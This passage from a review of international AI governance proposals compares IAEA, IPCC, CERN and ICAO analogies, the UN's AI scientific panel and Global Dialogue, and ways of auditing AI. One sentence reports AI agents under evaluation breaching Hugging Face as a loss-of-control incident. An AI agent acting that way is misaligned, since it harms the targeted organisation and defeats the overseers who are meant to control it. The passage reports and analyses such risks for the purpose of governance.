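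**Enforcement of standards or restrictions.** This model has attracted the most proposals, many of them some version of an IAEA for AI. Oliver Guest's International Agency for Artificial Intelligence would verify compliance through on-chip mechanisms and site visits. Drexel and Depp doubt that states would agree to such close oversight even if it worked. Others note that the IAEA acquired its powers slowly. It adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, four years after opening, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997.

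The slow start is a weaker objection than it seems, because if such a body needs forty years to mature, it will be late for AI whenever states create it, and waiting would make it later. Howard's objection is more fundamental, because he doubts that the body would be good even if it succeeded. He argues that central control over access to frontier models would favour the companies that already have them and criminals willing to steal them.

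**Stabilisation and emergency response.** Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board, named after the Financial Stability Board, where central bankers and finance officials watch for weaknesses in the world's financial system. It would coordinate national regulators and might block people from uploading very dangerous models. The main worry is that a response could come too late once a dangerous system is in use. This worry is strongest for a model that has already spread and much weaker for an attack that unfolds over weeks, because early warning would let other targets protect themselves.

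**International joint research.** "CERN for AI" is nearly as popular a slogan as "IAEA for AI", and people have used it for projects with opposite aims. LAION, a group that supports open AI research, called for a public supercomputer with at least 100,000 advanced chips and an open-source approach, which would spread AI capabilities. Andrea Miotti proposed confining them to a consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI facility, share results only after showing that they were safe, and depend on a moratorium everywhere else.

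Critics say a joint safety project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them and might leak the models it studied. Kaushik and Korda also reject the comparison with the Manhattan Project because that project had a single goal, while AI safety researchers disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

**Distribution of benefits and access.** Stafford and Trager compare AI with the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If one country is far ahead, those behind it may gain more by giving up the race in return for access to the technology than by staying in it. The leader benefits too, because it has fewer rivals. They call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect". But sharing a dual-use technology may also spread the means to misuse it. The bargain also works only for countries that think they can't catch up, so it offers little to two powers that each hope to win.

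The seven models overlap. The organisation Trager proposes belongs to the coordination group, but it would use trade restrictions for enforcement. Maas and Villalobos mention hybrids, such as a regulator that also monitors compliance, as a subject for further research.

### The IAEA fits four of the models

Maas and Villalobos cite the IAEA under several of their models. They list it under coordination, beside the UN bodies for aviation and shipping, and again under enforcement, where they single out its Department of Safeguards, which employs the inspectors. They list its reserve of nuclear fuel under the distribution of benefits, since a country that loses its normal supply can draw on it. They also name a 1986 agreement, under which states give the IAEA early notice of nuclear accidents, as a neglected example of emergency response.

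Someone who calls for an IAEA for AI could therefore mean any of these:

- a body that writes safety standards for national regulators to adopt
- an inspectorate with access to data centres
- a supplier of computing power or AI services to countries that accept conditions
- an office that governments must notify after a serious accident

These proposals would require very different things of states. To join an inspectorate, the United States and China would have to admit foreign inspectors to their most valuable laboratories. Under a notification agreement, they would only have to report accidents that might harm their neighbours. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is evidence about how states might respond to an inspectorate, but it has almost no bearing on whether they would agree to report accidents.

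Proposals that evoke the IAEA differ in purpose. The body that OpenAI's leaders asked for in 2023 falls under enforcement. Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel proposed an International Agency for AI, whose name recalls the IAEA, but it would convene experts and develop tools, so Maas and Villalobos place it under political consensus-building. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, used the IAEA as a model both for an AI safety agency and for sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries.

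The acronyms are confusing because two of the proposals share the abbreviation IAIO and three share IAIA. One of the IAIA proposals is an agreement about incidents involving autonomous weapons and would have no agency.

Critics of the analogy also focus on a particular part of the IAEA. Stewart argued that inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems as they do nuclear material, and recommended the agency's advisory missions on physical protection as a model instead. These teams visit a country at its invitation and review how well it protects nuclear material and facilities. An equivalent for AI could advise governments on protecting model weights from theft. That seems a good fit, given how easily thieves could copy weights, but it would not address a government or company that was building something dangerous itself.

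### Why the survey ranks nothing

Maas and Villalobos do not rate the seven models or pick a best one. They say they did not always assess whether a model achieves its aims, and they put that question first among five directions for further research. Scholars disagree about how to judge whether international law is effective. Some point to states that obey the letter of a treaty while evading its purpose, and others to norms that changed how states behave even where compliance was poor.

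Another obstacle, mentioned in the survey's conclusion, is that most of the proposals are vague. It is hard to judge whether an agency would work without knowing who votes, who pays and what happens to a member that refuses to cooperate. Ranking the models would not make much sense anyway, because they do different jobs. A government could want both the IPCC and the IAEA, for example.

The number of proposals under each model is tempting as a substitute for a ranking. Maas and Villalobos discuss more than a dozen proposals for enforcement and only two for emergency response. That is decent evidence of what people writing about AI had in mind by 2023, and it identifies a gap that researchers could fill. It is poor evidence of which body the world needs, for several reasons:

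- The same people appear repeatedly. Ho and colleagues have entries under five of the seven models, so 49 proposals do not represent 49 independent opinions.
- The survey counts only proposals for new bodies. Many people who wanted states to agree on norms preferred to use the G20 or an existing standards organisation, so the count understates support for that function.
- Fame affects the totals. The IAEA is probably the best-known international inspectorate, and a writer looking for a precedent is likely to think of it first.

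The number of critiques is just as misleading. Maas and Villalobos found few objections to emergency response, but they explain that few people had proposed it, so the small number of objections doesn't show that the idea holds up under scrutiny.

The totals are also out of date. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, reported that their number was still growing. The institutions states have set up are a better guide to what they will accept, and so far these bear little relation to the popularity of the models. States have created no AI body for enforcement, the most popular model, while the UN has created one for scientific consensus and another for political discussion.

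### The UN's scientific panel on AI

In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members promised to create an international scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, which also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution passed by consensus, but the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

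The panel fits the first of the survey's models. It reviews research on non-military AI and cannot set or enforce rules, according to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and is due to give governments a full report in 2027.

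The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also publish short papers on urgent subjects. The first, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), came out on 21 September 2026 and covered a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. According to the paper, the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict that severe loss of control would follow, but refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. The 2023 survey included a proposal by Kemp and others for a panel that would combine regular assessments with quick ones on special issues. The UN panel is close to that design, but it reports every year, while Kemp and others suggested a report every three years.

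### Whether the critics of a scientific panel were right

Roberts's warning about immaturity has proved partly right. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, compares the UN's AI panel with the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He says governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel should settle its procedures. In the older bodies, a meeting of all member states decides matters such as conflicts of interest and how to approve a report. The AI panel had to work these out itself while writing its first report.

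The AI panel still finished that report within five months of its members' appointment, while an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. Much of the difference comes from the steps the AI panel skips, above all government approval. Oweke notes that the IPCC's long cycles allow extensive review. The AI panel could also draw on the *International AI Safety Report*, led by Bengio, which reviewed the science for governments in 2025, so the field had more groundwork than Roberts described.

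The objection in the survey that has held up best comes from Bak-Coleman and others, who expected a panel on digital technology to have more trouble than the IPCC because companies restrict access to the data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) more or less confirms this in its preliminary report, which describes the institutions needed for independent assessment as "embryonic" and says that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the panel criticises developers for assessing their own systems and then relies on evidence from developers and people close to them. The panel has little choice, since it has no power to make companies hand anything over, but it could explain how it corrects for the problem, as Tucker and colleagues ask.

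A panel that depends on companies for evidence should be clearly independent of them, and this panel's record is mixed. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues found that the preliminary report named the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and included no declarations of members' interests. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. Dignum herself sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from people who opposed it from the start.

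Ho and colleagues had expected politicisation. The American vote against the Panel's members fits that prediction, as do the negotiations Oweke describes. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the Panel, and richer countries fiercely resisted this. The Panel's text seems better protected from political influence. Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether states could filter the findings, as they do when they approve the IPCC's summary line by line. The Panel has since stated that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

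Only the AI panel's members have approved its findings, which makes the findings more credible as science but easier for a hostile government to ignore. A government that has approved a summary line by line can't easily disown it afterwards.

Maas and Villalobos themselves predicted that, without decisive evidence, a panel might provoke open disagreement among AI researchers. In public, the opposite has happened. The preliminary report presents a "broad consensus", with a disclaimer that no member is expected to endorse every point. Forty people from countries including the United States, China, Russia and Iran put their names to the statement that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Tucker and colleagues object that the report smooths over disagreements, which the panel's mandate requires it to document alongside consensus.

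They have a point, because readers can't tell which findings all forty members would defend and which a few only tolerated. Publishing the dissents would show this, and would also show whether Maas and Villalobos were wrong about the disagreement or only about whether the public would see it.

### The Global Dialogue

The panel's reports feed into the Global Dialogue, which belongs to the survey's second model. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations from 163 countries attended its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Membership is open to all states, which avoids the argument about whether to invite China but does not ensure equal enthusiasm. The United States sent a working-level official, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

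The survey's critics said that a body with so many members might agree only on the lowest common denominator. After one session, that looks about right. The co-chairs' summary, as the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports it, identifies four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI holds promise for development and has wide-ranging implications
- gaps in computing power, skills and institutions affect which countries benefit
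- human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout AI's life cycle
- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone

Few if any governments would disagree with any of these, and none of them limits what anyone may build. The consultations before the meeting show why the agreement stayed general. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

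It may be unfair to expect more from two days of talks whose stated purpose was to exchange practices and encourage common approaches. Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Under the resolution, quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the Dialogue will "initially" be held in the two host cities, so the General Assembly could extend it. If it doesn't, the panel will continue after the forum it was meant to inform has ended, since its members' term runs to February 2029.

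### Functions that still have no AI body

Villalobos later moved to the Future of Life Institute, where he is the contact for a tracker of international efforts on AI. The institute's *Global Governance of AI*, which dates from before the panel began work, reports that states had generally not created the institutions people recommended, with the panel and the Dialogue as the only possible exceptions. It found no initiatives on checking compliance or responding to emergencies.

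China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization is the closest thing to an addition since then. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. China presents it as a way to help countries build their own AI, so it would probably count as coordination combined with the distribution of benefits. Tanner and colleagues report that experts at a meeting that month said it had no Western members, few African ones and no clear commitments. It also illustrates a regime complex, in which several partly overlapping institutions govern one issue and none is in overall charge. In his 2024 talk, Maas quoted two scholars who thought a single comprehensive regime might work better but that states rarely choose one.

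The missing emergency body now looks like the most serious gap. The scientific panel explained the Hugging Face breach about two months after it became public, which is quick for a scientific assessment but far too slow for a warning. Nuclear diplomacy offers an encouraging precedent, because states adopted the 1986 convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. That convention needed no inspectors, and a notification agreement for AI wouldn't need them either.

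## Studies that match AI governance functions to existing institutions

The Institute for Law & AI's survey sorted other people's proposals. Several researchers have instead started by listing the functions that international AI governance would involve. For each function, they look for an existing body that does the same for another problem and consider how AI differs. They then recommend a new body, a change to an existing one, or a mixture.

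Allen and Chan's comparison, and Vermeer's, depended on how closely AI resembles another technology. Matching functions to institutions depends on this much less, because two otherwise different problems can require the same function. For example, governments want someone to summarise the research on both climate change and AI. But this method finds precedents only for the functions on its list, so the choice of functions matters a great deal. An institution may also work well because of outside conditions that AI governance lacks.

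Microsoft invited experts who had studied or worked in six institutions to a day-long workshop on AI governance at its Redmond campus. The six were the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), CERN, the IAEA, the IPCC, the Financial Stability Board and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The same institutions appear in most of the studies below.

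### Eight functions and four goals

Ho and colleagues wrote an early study of this kind in July 2023. The eleven authors were mostly academics and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two companies that an international body would have to oversee. They named four goals for international action: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, making AI development and use safe, and managing geopolitical risks, such as states being tempted to regulate less to win a race. For each goal, they marked each of eight functions yes, no or maybe.

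| Function | Goals rated "yes" | Goals rated "maybe" | Proposed body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do or support safety research | None | Safety | AI Safety Project |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Spreading benefits, safety | None | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Develop frontier AI | None | Spreading benefits, safety, geopolitics | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Distribute AI and enable access | Spreading benefits | Safety, geopolitics | Frontier AI Collaborative |
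| Set safety norms and standards | Harmonising rules, safety | None | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Help countries apply the standards | Harmonising rules, safety | None | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Monitor compliance | Geopolitics | Safety | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Control inputs such as chips | Geopolitics | Safety | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

Unlike Allen and Chan's or Vermeer's, these ratings concern what an international body could add, rather than AI itself or any precedent. This is why the AI Safety Project, in the top row, has only one "maybe" in its favor. Ho and colleagues value safety research, but they think an international effort helps only if it speeds up the research or spreads the results further. They justify the ratings briefly and give no scoring rule, so another group might well change some of the maybes to yes or no.

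### Four bodies and the doubts about each

The Commission on Frontier AI would gather experts to report on what advanced AI can do and how to manage it. Its models are the IPCC, the similar body for biodiversity, and the panel that assesses ozone science under the Montreal Protocol. Ho and colleagues point out that 234 scientists wrote the IPCC's recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers, and that research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce by comparison. They suggest that a commission could help fill this gap by publishing research agendas and a shared vocabulary. They also expect that broad membership would make agreement harder. They conclude that the aim is worthwhile in most circumstances, but that the commission might fail and less official panels might keep up with AI better. The UN's scientific panel is the closest existing body.

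The Advanced AI Governance Organization would write standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do. Its precedents vary in how much they intrude on states. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, countries report on themselves. ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) check whether a country has adopted good rules and sometimes whether it enforces them, while the IAEA sends inspectors to facilities. Ho and colleagues think that the more intrusive the monitoring is, the harder it will be to get agreement.

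An AI organisation would face a problem of scope that the precedents hardly had. Few people own a reactor or an airliner, but billions use AI, and frontier models are soon outdated and widely available. The organisation would have to keep deciding which systems it governs. A threshold fixed in a treaty would soon go out of date, and states would be reluctant to let officials change it. Ho and colleagues recommend focusing on advanced systems that pose global risks but admit that the line is hard to draw.

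The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or builds advanced AI and shares it with people whom the market serves badly. Two of its four precedents, Gavi and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, try to get medicines to as many people as possible. The other two are the IAEA's reserve of nuclear fuel and the Atomic Development Authority, an international body proposed in the Baruch Plan. The plan failed, so the Authority provides no evidence about how such a body would perform.

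The two pairs reflect two purposes. In its more ambitious form, the Collaborative would control AI powerful enough to reassure countries that were losing the race, and would use it to repair security holes or detect misuse. Ho and colleagues recognize that the AI best suited to protecting people may also be the most dangerous to share. They suggest excluding states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends, or admitting only those that accept common rules. Either would make the Collaborative less like Gavi, which does not have this problem because a measles vaccine cannot be used as a weapon, and more like the nuclear bargain. Ho and colleagues also doubt that access would help poor countries much without education, infrastructure and local businesses.

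The AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together with large computing resources, modeled on CERN and the fusion experiment ITER. Chatham House describes a similar idea, an international coalition for AI research inspired by CERN, as increasingly prominent. Ho and colleagues worry that the project could draw safety researchers away from developers, and that companies would refuse access to their models for fear of theft. They suggest joint appointments, and note that researchers can do some testing through ordinary paid access to a model. Studying a model's internal workings requires the weights, but an older model is often enough.

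CERN is a poor guide to the access problem because its physicists built their own accelerators and never needed a private company's permission to study one. An AI project would have to either depend on developers' goodwill or train frontier models itself, which would make it another competitor in the race.

Ho and colleagues say that one institution could combine several of these roles, and that the commission and the safety project are an obvious pair to combine. They don't claim their grouping is the best. They use the precedents mainly to show that bodies of each kind can exist, and they say little about how well each has worked.

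### Why Klein and Patrick expect a regime complex

*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) criticises the habit of listing institutions as models for AI without examining whether they fit. It reduces AI governance to four functions (building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and promoting collective security) and examines the most popular precedents for each.

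Klein and Patrick's main objection to the IPCC as a model for the science function is its slow review cycle, which would leave a report on AI out of date when it appeared. They prefer separate panels on separate subjects, as under the Montreal Protocol, with someone watching for new dangers between reports. They also want the scientific body to keep a public register of advances in civilian AI, with an information exchange on genetically modified organisms as the precedent.

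The usual models for standards are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO). ICAO audits countries rather than airlines. It publishes its safety audit results but shares security audit results only with its members. If an airline breaks the rules, all member states are supposed to keep it out of their airspace. The IMO's audits became compulsory only in 2016, and it has no comparable penalties. Klein and Patrick think neither body suits AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a single industry. They would rather have existing agencies learn about AI, so that ICAO writes rules for AI in aircraft and the World Health Organization writes rules for AI in medicine.

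Assigning AI to existing sector institutions is sensible for AI in aircraft, but it leaves general-purpose models without an obvious regulator, since the same model may help with a diagnosis, a cyberattack and a homework essay. Klein and Patrick expect technical standards bodies and groups of like-minded countries to fill part of this gap. They cite the Financial Action Task Force as an encouraging example. The G7 founded it in 1989, and the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards. They also point out that the International Civil Aviation Organization gives companies no vote, whereas in the International Labour Organization each country sends two government delegates, one employer and one worker. Companies know the most about frontier AI, which is a reason to give them seats, but this would also give them a say in their own regulation.

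On sharing benefits, Klein and Patrick compare Gavi's approach with that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises peaceful nuclear technology to countries that accept safeguards. They expect AI to fall between the two. They argue that the nuclear bargain held because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear material, so a country that disliked the conditions had no alternative supplier. A country that dislikes Western conditions on AI might turn to China instead.

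On security, they doubt that an IAEA for AI is feasible soon. They give the usual reasons, that AI is easier to hide than a weapons programme and its dangers were less concrete, and add that private companies with little reason to slow down led the work. They suggest starting with codes of conduct, shared early warning and confidence-building measures such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. For a threat that may be remote, they propose asteroid tracking as a model. Astronomers had found 95% of the estimated 1,000 near-Earth objects more than a kilometre wide, but only 42% of those over 140 metres, which are large enough to destroy a city.

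Klein and Patrick therefore expect a regime complex to emerge, and give three reasons why it would suit AI:

- Different institutions can work on different problems at the same time.
- Membership can vary, so that everyone joins some discussions and only a few states join others.
- Governments can make progress through declarations and informal groups without waiting for treaties.

They also acknowledge two drawbacks. With nobody in charge, the institutions may leave gaps or duplicate one another's work, and dissatisfied governments can turn to a friendlier forum or create a rival one. They cite cyberspace as an example of how serious these problems can become.

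Their conclusion is more a forecast that rivalry will prevent a single institution than a judgment that one would be worse. The forecast has been quite accurate. They expected a scientific body first, with standards taking longer and security agreements being the hardest, and the UN created a scientific body 17 months later. They also expected competing forums, and Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, describes China's new AI cooperation organisation drawing in developing countries while the UN builds its own bodies. They were too hopeful about crisis response, which they thought might be feasible in the short term. They also praised the IAEA's record, "thus far" including Iran, before the agency lost track of Iran's uranium.

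### Modules and building blocks

Leone De Castris and Thomas (2024), in *The potential functions of an international institution for AI safety*, study how other fields handle safety internationally, along with the new national AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. They sort the possible functions into technical research and cooperation, safeguards and evaluations, and support for policymaking. In what they call a modular view, governments could assign these functions to existing institutions or create a new one.

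The national institutes are worth including because they are the only precedents in any of these studies that deal with AI itself. However, they had hardly any history in 2024, and governments can change them quickly. In 2025, Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes.

The Future of Life Institute's online comparison uses seven building blocks: red lines (practices that states would prohibit everywhere), safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency response, benefit sharing, compliance mechanisms and institutional arrangements. It compares current AI initiatives rather than older institutions, and rates what each does on a topic as nonexistent, insufficient or sufficient. Each rating above "nonexistent" has a written justification, so readers can dispute individual ratings. Most frameworks don't offer this.

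The gaps it found in compliance and emergency response count as gaps only if one accepts its list. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, lists red lines as its first block. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked for companies developing frontier AI, do not list prohibitions as a separate function, though a body that set standards could presumably issue some.

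Emergency response is a more serious difference. Ho and colleagues' 2023 paper leaves it out of its eight functions, so none of its four institutions has the job of warning governments or organising help after an incident such as an AI-driven attack on hospitals. Klein and Patrick treat it as part of collective security, and the Future of Life Institute gives it a block of its own.

The choice of precedents also affects how studies treat input controls. Ho and colleagues assign this function to their Governance Organization, but the precedents they give for it (ICAO, the IAEA and FATF) don't control inputs. In the nuclear field, the Nuclear Suppliers Group does this, with 48 countries agreeing on conditions for exporting nuclear goods. Klein and Patrick do examine the Suppliers Group, and find that Western governments face a dilemma because they want both to deny China advanced chips and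 to encourage it to cooperate.

The studies agree that no single precedent is enough, and Hatz finds the same view among many writers who draw on nuclear history. The studies disagree more about when to introduce verification and enforcement. The Future of Life Institute wants both built into any agreement, Ho and colleagues leave room to add them later, and Klein and Patrick would begin with measures that need neither.

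### What a mixture can lose

An AI institution made from the best parts of several others could fail if it lacks the outside support those parts depend on. For example, the IAEA's inspectors are useful partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges most countries to accept them and because the agency can report a violator to the Security Council. An AI institution that copied the inspectors would not automatically have a similar treaty or access to the Council.

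India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the IAEA but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors see only the facilities that each government has agreed to open. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly has them. They stayed out of the treaty largely to keep the option of building these weapons, so staying out did not cause their weapons programmes. Still, the IAEA could do much less about them than about a treaty member.

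Dividing the work among several bodies also makes it harder to tie benefits to compliance. The IAEA both helps countries with nuclear energy and inspects them, so it can make help conditional on inspection, as it does with its fuel reserve. If one AI body distributed models and computing power while another checked compliance, a country could fail the checks and still receive the benefits. The two bodies would need an agreement to act together, and Klein and Patrick concede that a regime complex has no coordinator to arrange one.

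The best reply is that other institutions get results without the Security Council because other pressures discourage noncompliance. Each of these pressures has a proposed counterpart for AI.

| Body | What puts pressure on countries | Proposed equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Treaty obligations and referral to the Security Council | Advanced chips only for countries with certified AI regulation (Belfield) |
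| ICAO | Other countries can close their airspace | Import restrictions on AI from uncertified countries (Ho and colleagues) |
| FATF | Banks do less business with blacklisted countries | Companies avoid countries with low ratings (Klein and Patrick) |

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the strongest example, since many non-member countries follow its standards even though it is an informal group with no treaty. Private banks do most of the punishing, by avoiding blacklisted countries out of caution. It isn't clear that AI companies would behave the same way. A bank risks fines by dealing with a blacklisted country, whereas an AI company might be drawn to a country with lax rules unless its home government penalised it.

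Some governance functions, such as scientific panels and accident reporting, need no pressure because they can be useful even if several countries ignore them. Governments can therefore copy them from other fields with much less risk. The objection matters most for inspection, restrictions and other functions that a powerful state might want to escape.

### Belfield's answer using chips

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that ICAO, the IMO and FATF have no non-proliferation regime behind them, while the IAEA has the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield proposes AI versions of both the IAEA and the treaty. An International AI Agency would write safeguards, monitor data centres and promote access to AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar exports of the most advanced chips to any state without regulation that the agency had certified.

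The plan relies on the small number of companies that can supply the equipment. Each type of dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three. On this measure, the supply of chips is easier to control than that of nuclear goods. Belfield would begin with a registry that gives every advanced chip an identity number, then add random audits, and later build features into the chips to support monitoring.

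Belfield also answers three common criticisms of the IAEA model:

- Governments don't agree on AI's risks as they agreed on nuclear risks in 1957. Belfield replies that major states already see frontier AI as a security problem, and that testing models will produce evidence on the rest.
- AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that inspectors could still monitor the equipment that trains it.
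- The IAEA has failed. Belfield thinks most assessments judge it remarkably successful.

The second reply is the strongest, though it fails once a model has spread. Belfield acknowledges that the plan assumes progress will keep requiring more computing power. Better algorithms, or ways of training across many scattered sites, would weaken the plan.

Politics may be the bigger obstacle. The threat to withhold chips is strongest against countries that import them and have no alternative. It is weak against the United States, which dominates chip design and would be one of the main enforcers, and against China as long as Washington already restricts China's supply. An offer of more chips might persuade China to accept inspections, but the United States would have to want the inspections more than the advantage it gets from the restrictions. Belfield's fourth proposal, an American-led project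 in which allies would train frontier models together, might make such a deal harder to reach, though the plan ends with agreements with adversaries.

### Newer comparisons and the UN's next step

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which draws on nuclear, climate, trade and health institutions, attributes the IAEA's mix of coercion and cooperation to its work on nuclear safety. But the agency's compulsory inspections check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons, and it reviews how safely a country runs its reactors by invitation. An AI body modelled on the safety work would have far less power than the paper suggests.

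*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how IAEA safeguards centre on accounting for all the nuclear material in a country, with seals and cameras as a backup. AI inspections modelled on the IAEA's would therefore need something to count, which means chips rather than models.

The UN has followed the functional method, starting with the easier tasks. In 2023, its advisory body on AI presumed that there would be several institutions. In its final report in 2024, the body did not recommend an international AI agency, but said that one might become necessary if the risks grew. The UN then created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

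In 2026 the emphasis moved towards control. A candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI's chief executive was due to brief the Security Council on AI (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). In November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to set up a framework for managing AI risks by the following year, with independent and credible oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

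"Oversight" could mean auditing national regulators, as ICAO does, or inspecting data centres, as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. Audits would be easier to agree on within a year, because no foreign inspector would need to enter a company's premises. But they require each country to have a regulator. The Brussels Times reports that leading executives met President Trump in September and signed an agreement that relies mainly on companies regulating themselves.

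## Comparisons with aviation, medicine, finance and other regulated industries

An international body can audit national regulators only where they exist, and few countries have one for frontier AI. Some researchers therefore compare AI with things governments already regulate at home, such as airliners, medicines and company accounts. Hatz counts domestic safety regulation as one of four areas where researchers draw on nuclear history, and notes that the EU's AI Act borrows from product safety law instead.

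Treaty studies have to explain why a rival state would admit inspectors. Domestic regulation mostly avoids that problem because a government can pass a law and enforce it in court, though it still has to decide who tests a product, when, and who may stop its sale. But domestic law has a shorter reach. A government can keep an unsafe foreign airliner out of its airspace, but it can't do much about a foreign open-weight model that anyone can download.

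### Approval before sale usually followed a disaster

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poisonous solvent, and it killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they sold it. A 1962 law, passed after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, also required them to show that the drug worked. In aviation, a collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956 led Congress to create what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

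The FDA approves a drug for particular uses. The FAA certifies the design of an aircraft, and the airline and its pilots need separate certificates. A government could likewise approve each AI model, license each developer, or do both. Approving models would catch a dangerous model from a careful company. Licensing developers would also cover what happens before release, such as how well a company protects its model weights from theft.

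Allen and Chan had found that safety improved when governments gave a dedicated organisation money and authority. The industry studies examine how much of the testing such an organisation should do itself.

### Nine auditing regimes

Merlin Stein and four colleagues took up that question in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They studied eight American auditing regimes and one European one, choosing critical sectors with a lot of new patents. They rated each on seven features, using public data as a stand-in for each:

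- uncertainty about the risks (the length of international standards and the share still in draft)
- harm to outsiders (the UK's National Risk Register)
- public attention (Google News results)
- market concentration (an index that economists use for this)
- the cost of checking a company's claims (how invasive the tests are)
- the sensitivity of the information (how strictly governments restrict it)
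- the rarity of the skills (salaries)

They scored low ratings as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and averaged the scores. They also recorded who developed the test, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

| Regime | Average rating | Steps in which the public body takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | All three |
| Civil aircraft | 2.43 | All three |
| Medical software | 2.29 | All three |
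| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | All three |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | Two |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | Developing the test |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.50 | Developing the test |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Developing the test |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Developing the test |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 | Undecided |

Public bodies do more in industries with higher ratings, and the match is surprisingly close. This may be partly because Stein and colleagues judged sensitivity by government secrecy rules and the cost of checking by the tests that auditing rules require. Governments that already supervise an industry closely tend to have more of both. An industry can therefore score high because it is regulated, and the bottom of AI's sensitivity range is low because few rules restricted information about it in 2024.

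Some of the other stand-ins are odd. The search term "cyber security nuclear plant" produced more than three times as many news results as "plane", so aircraft scored lower for public attention. The study rated medical software high for harm to outsiders based on a risk register entry about accidents with dangerous goods. The register lists the expected impact of these accidents as limited, so under the study's thresholds the rating should be low, which would put medical software level with online platforms. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and depend on the cases they chose.

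A bigger problem is that the study records who audits but not whether the audits work, so a rule that copies existing arrangements will copy their mistakes too. Credit ratings score low for harm to outsiders, and private firms do most of the auditing. Yet before 2008, the rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and gave top marks to many securities that later collapsed. The FAA takes part in every step in aviation, but it left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people.

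### A rule in three steps

From the nine cases Stein and colleagues derive a procedure for deciding who should carry out a given audit:

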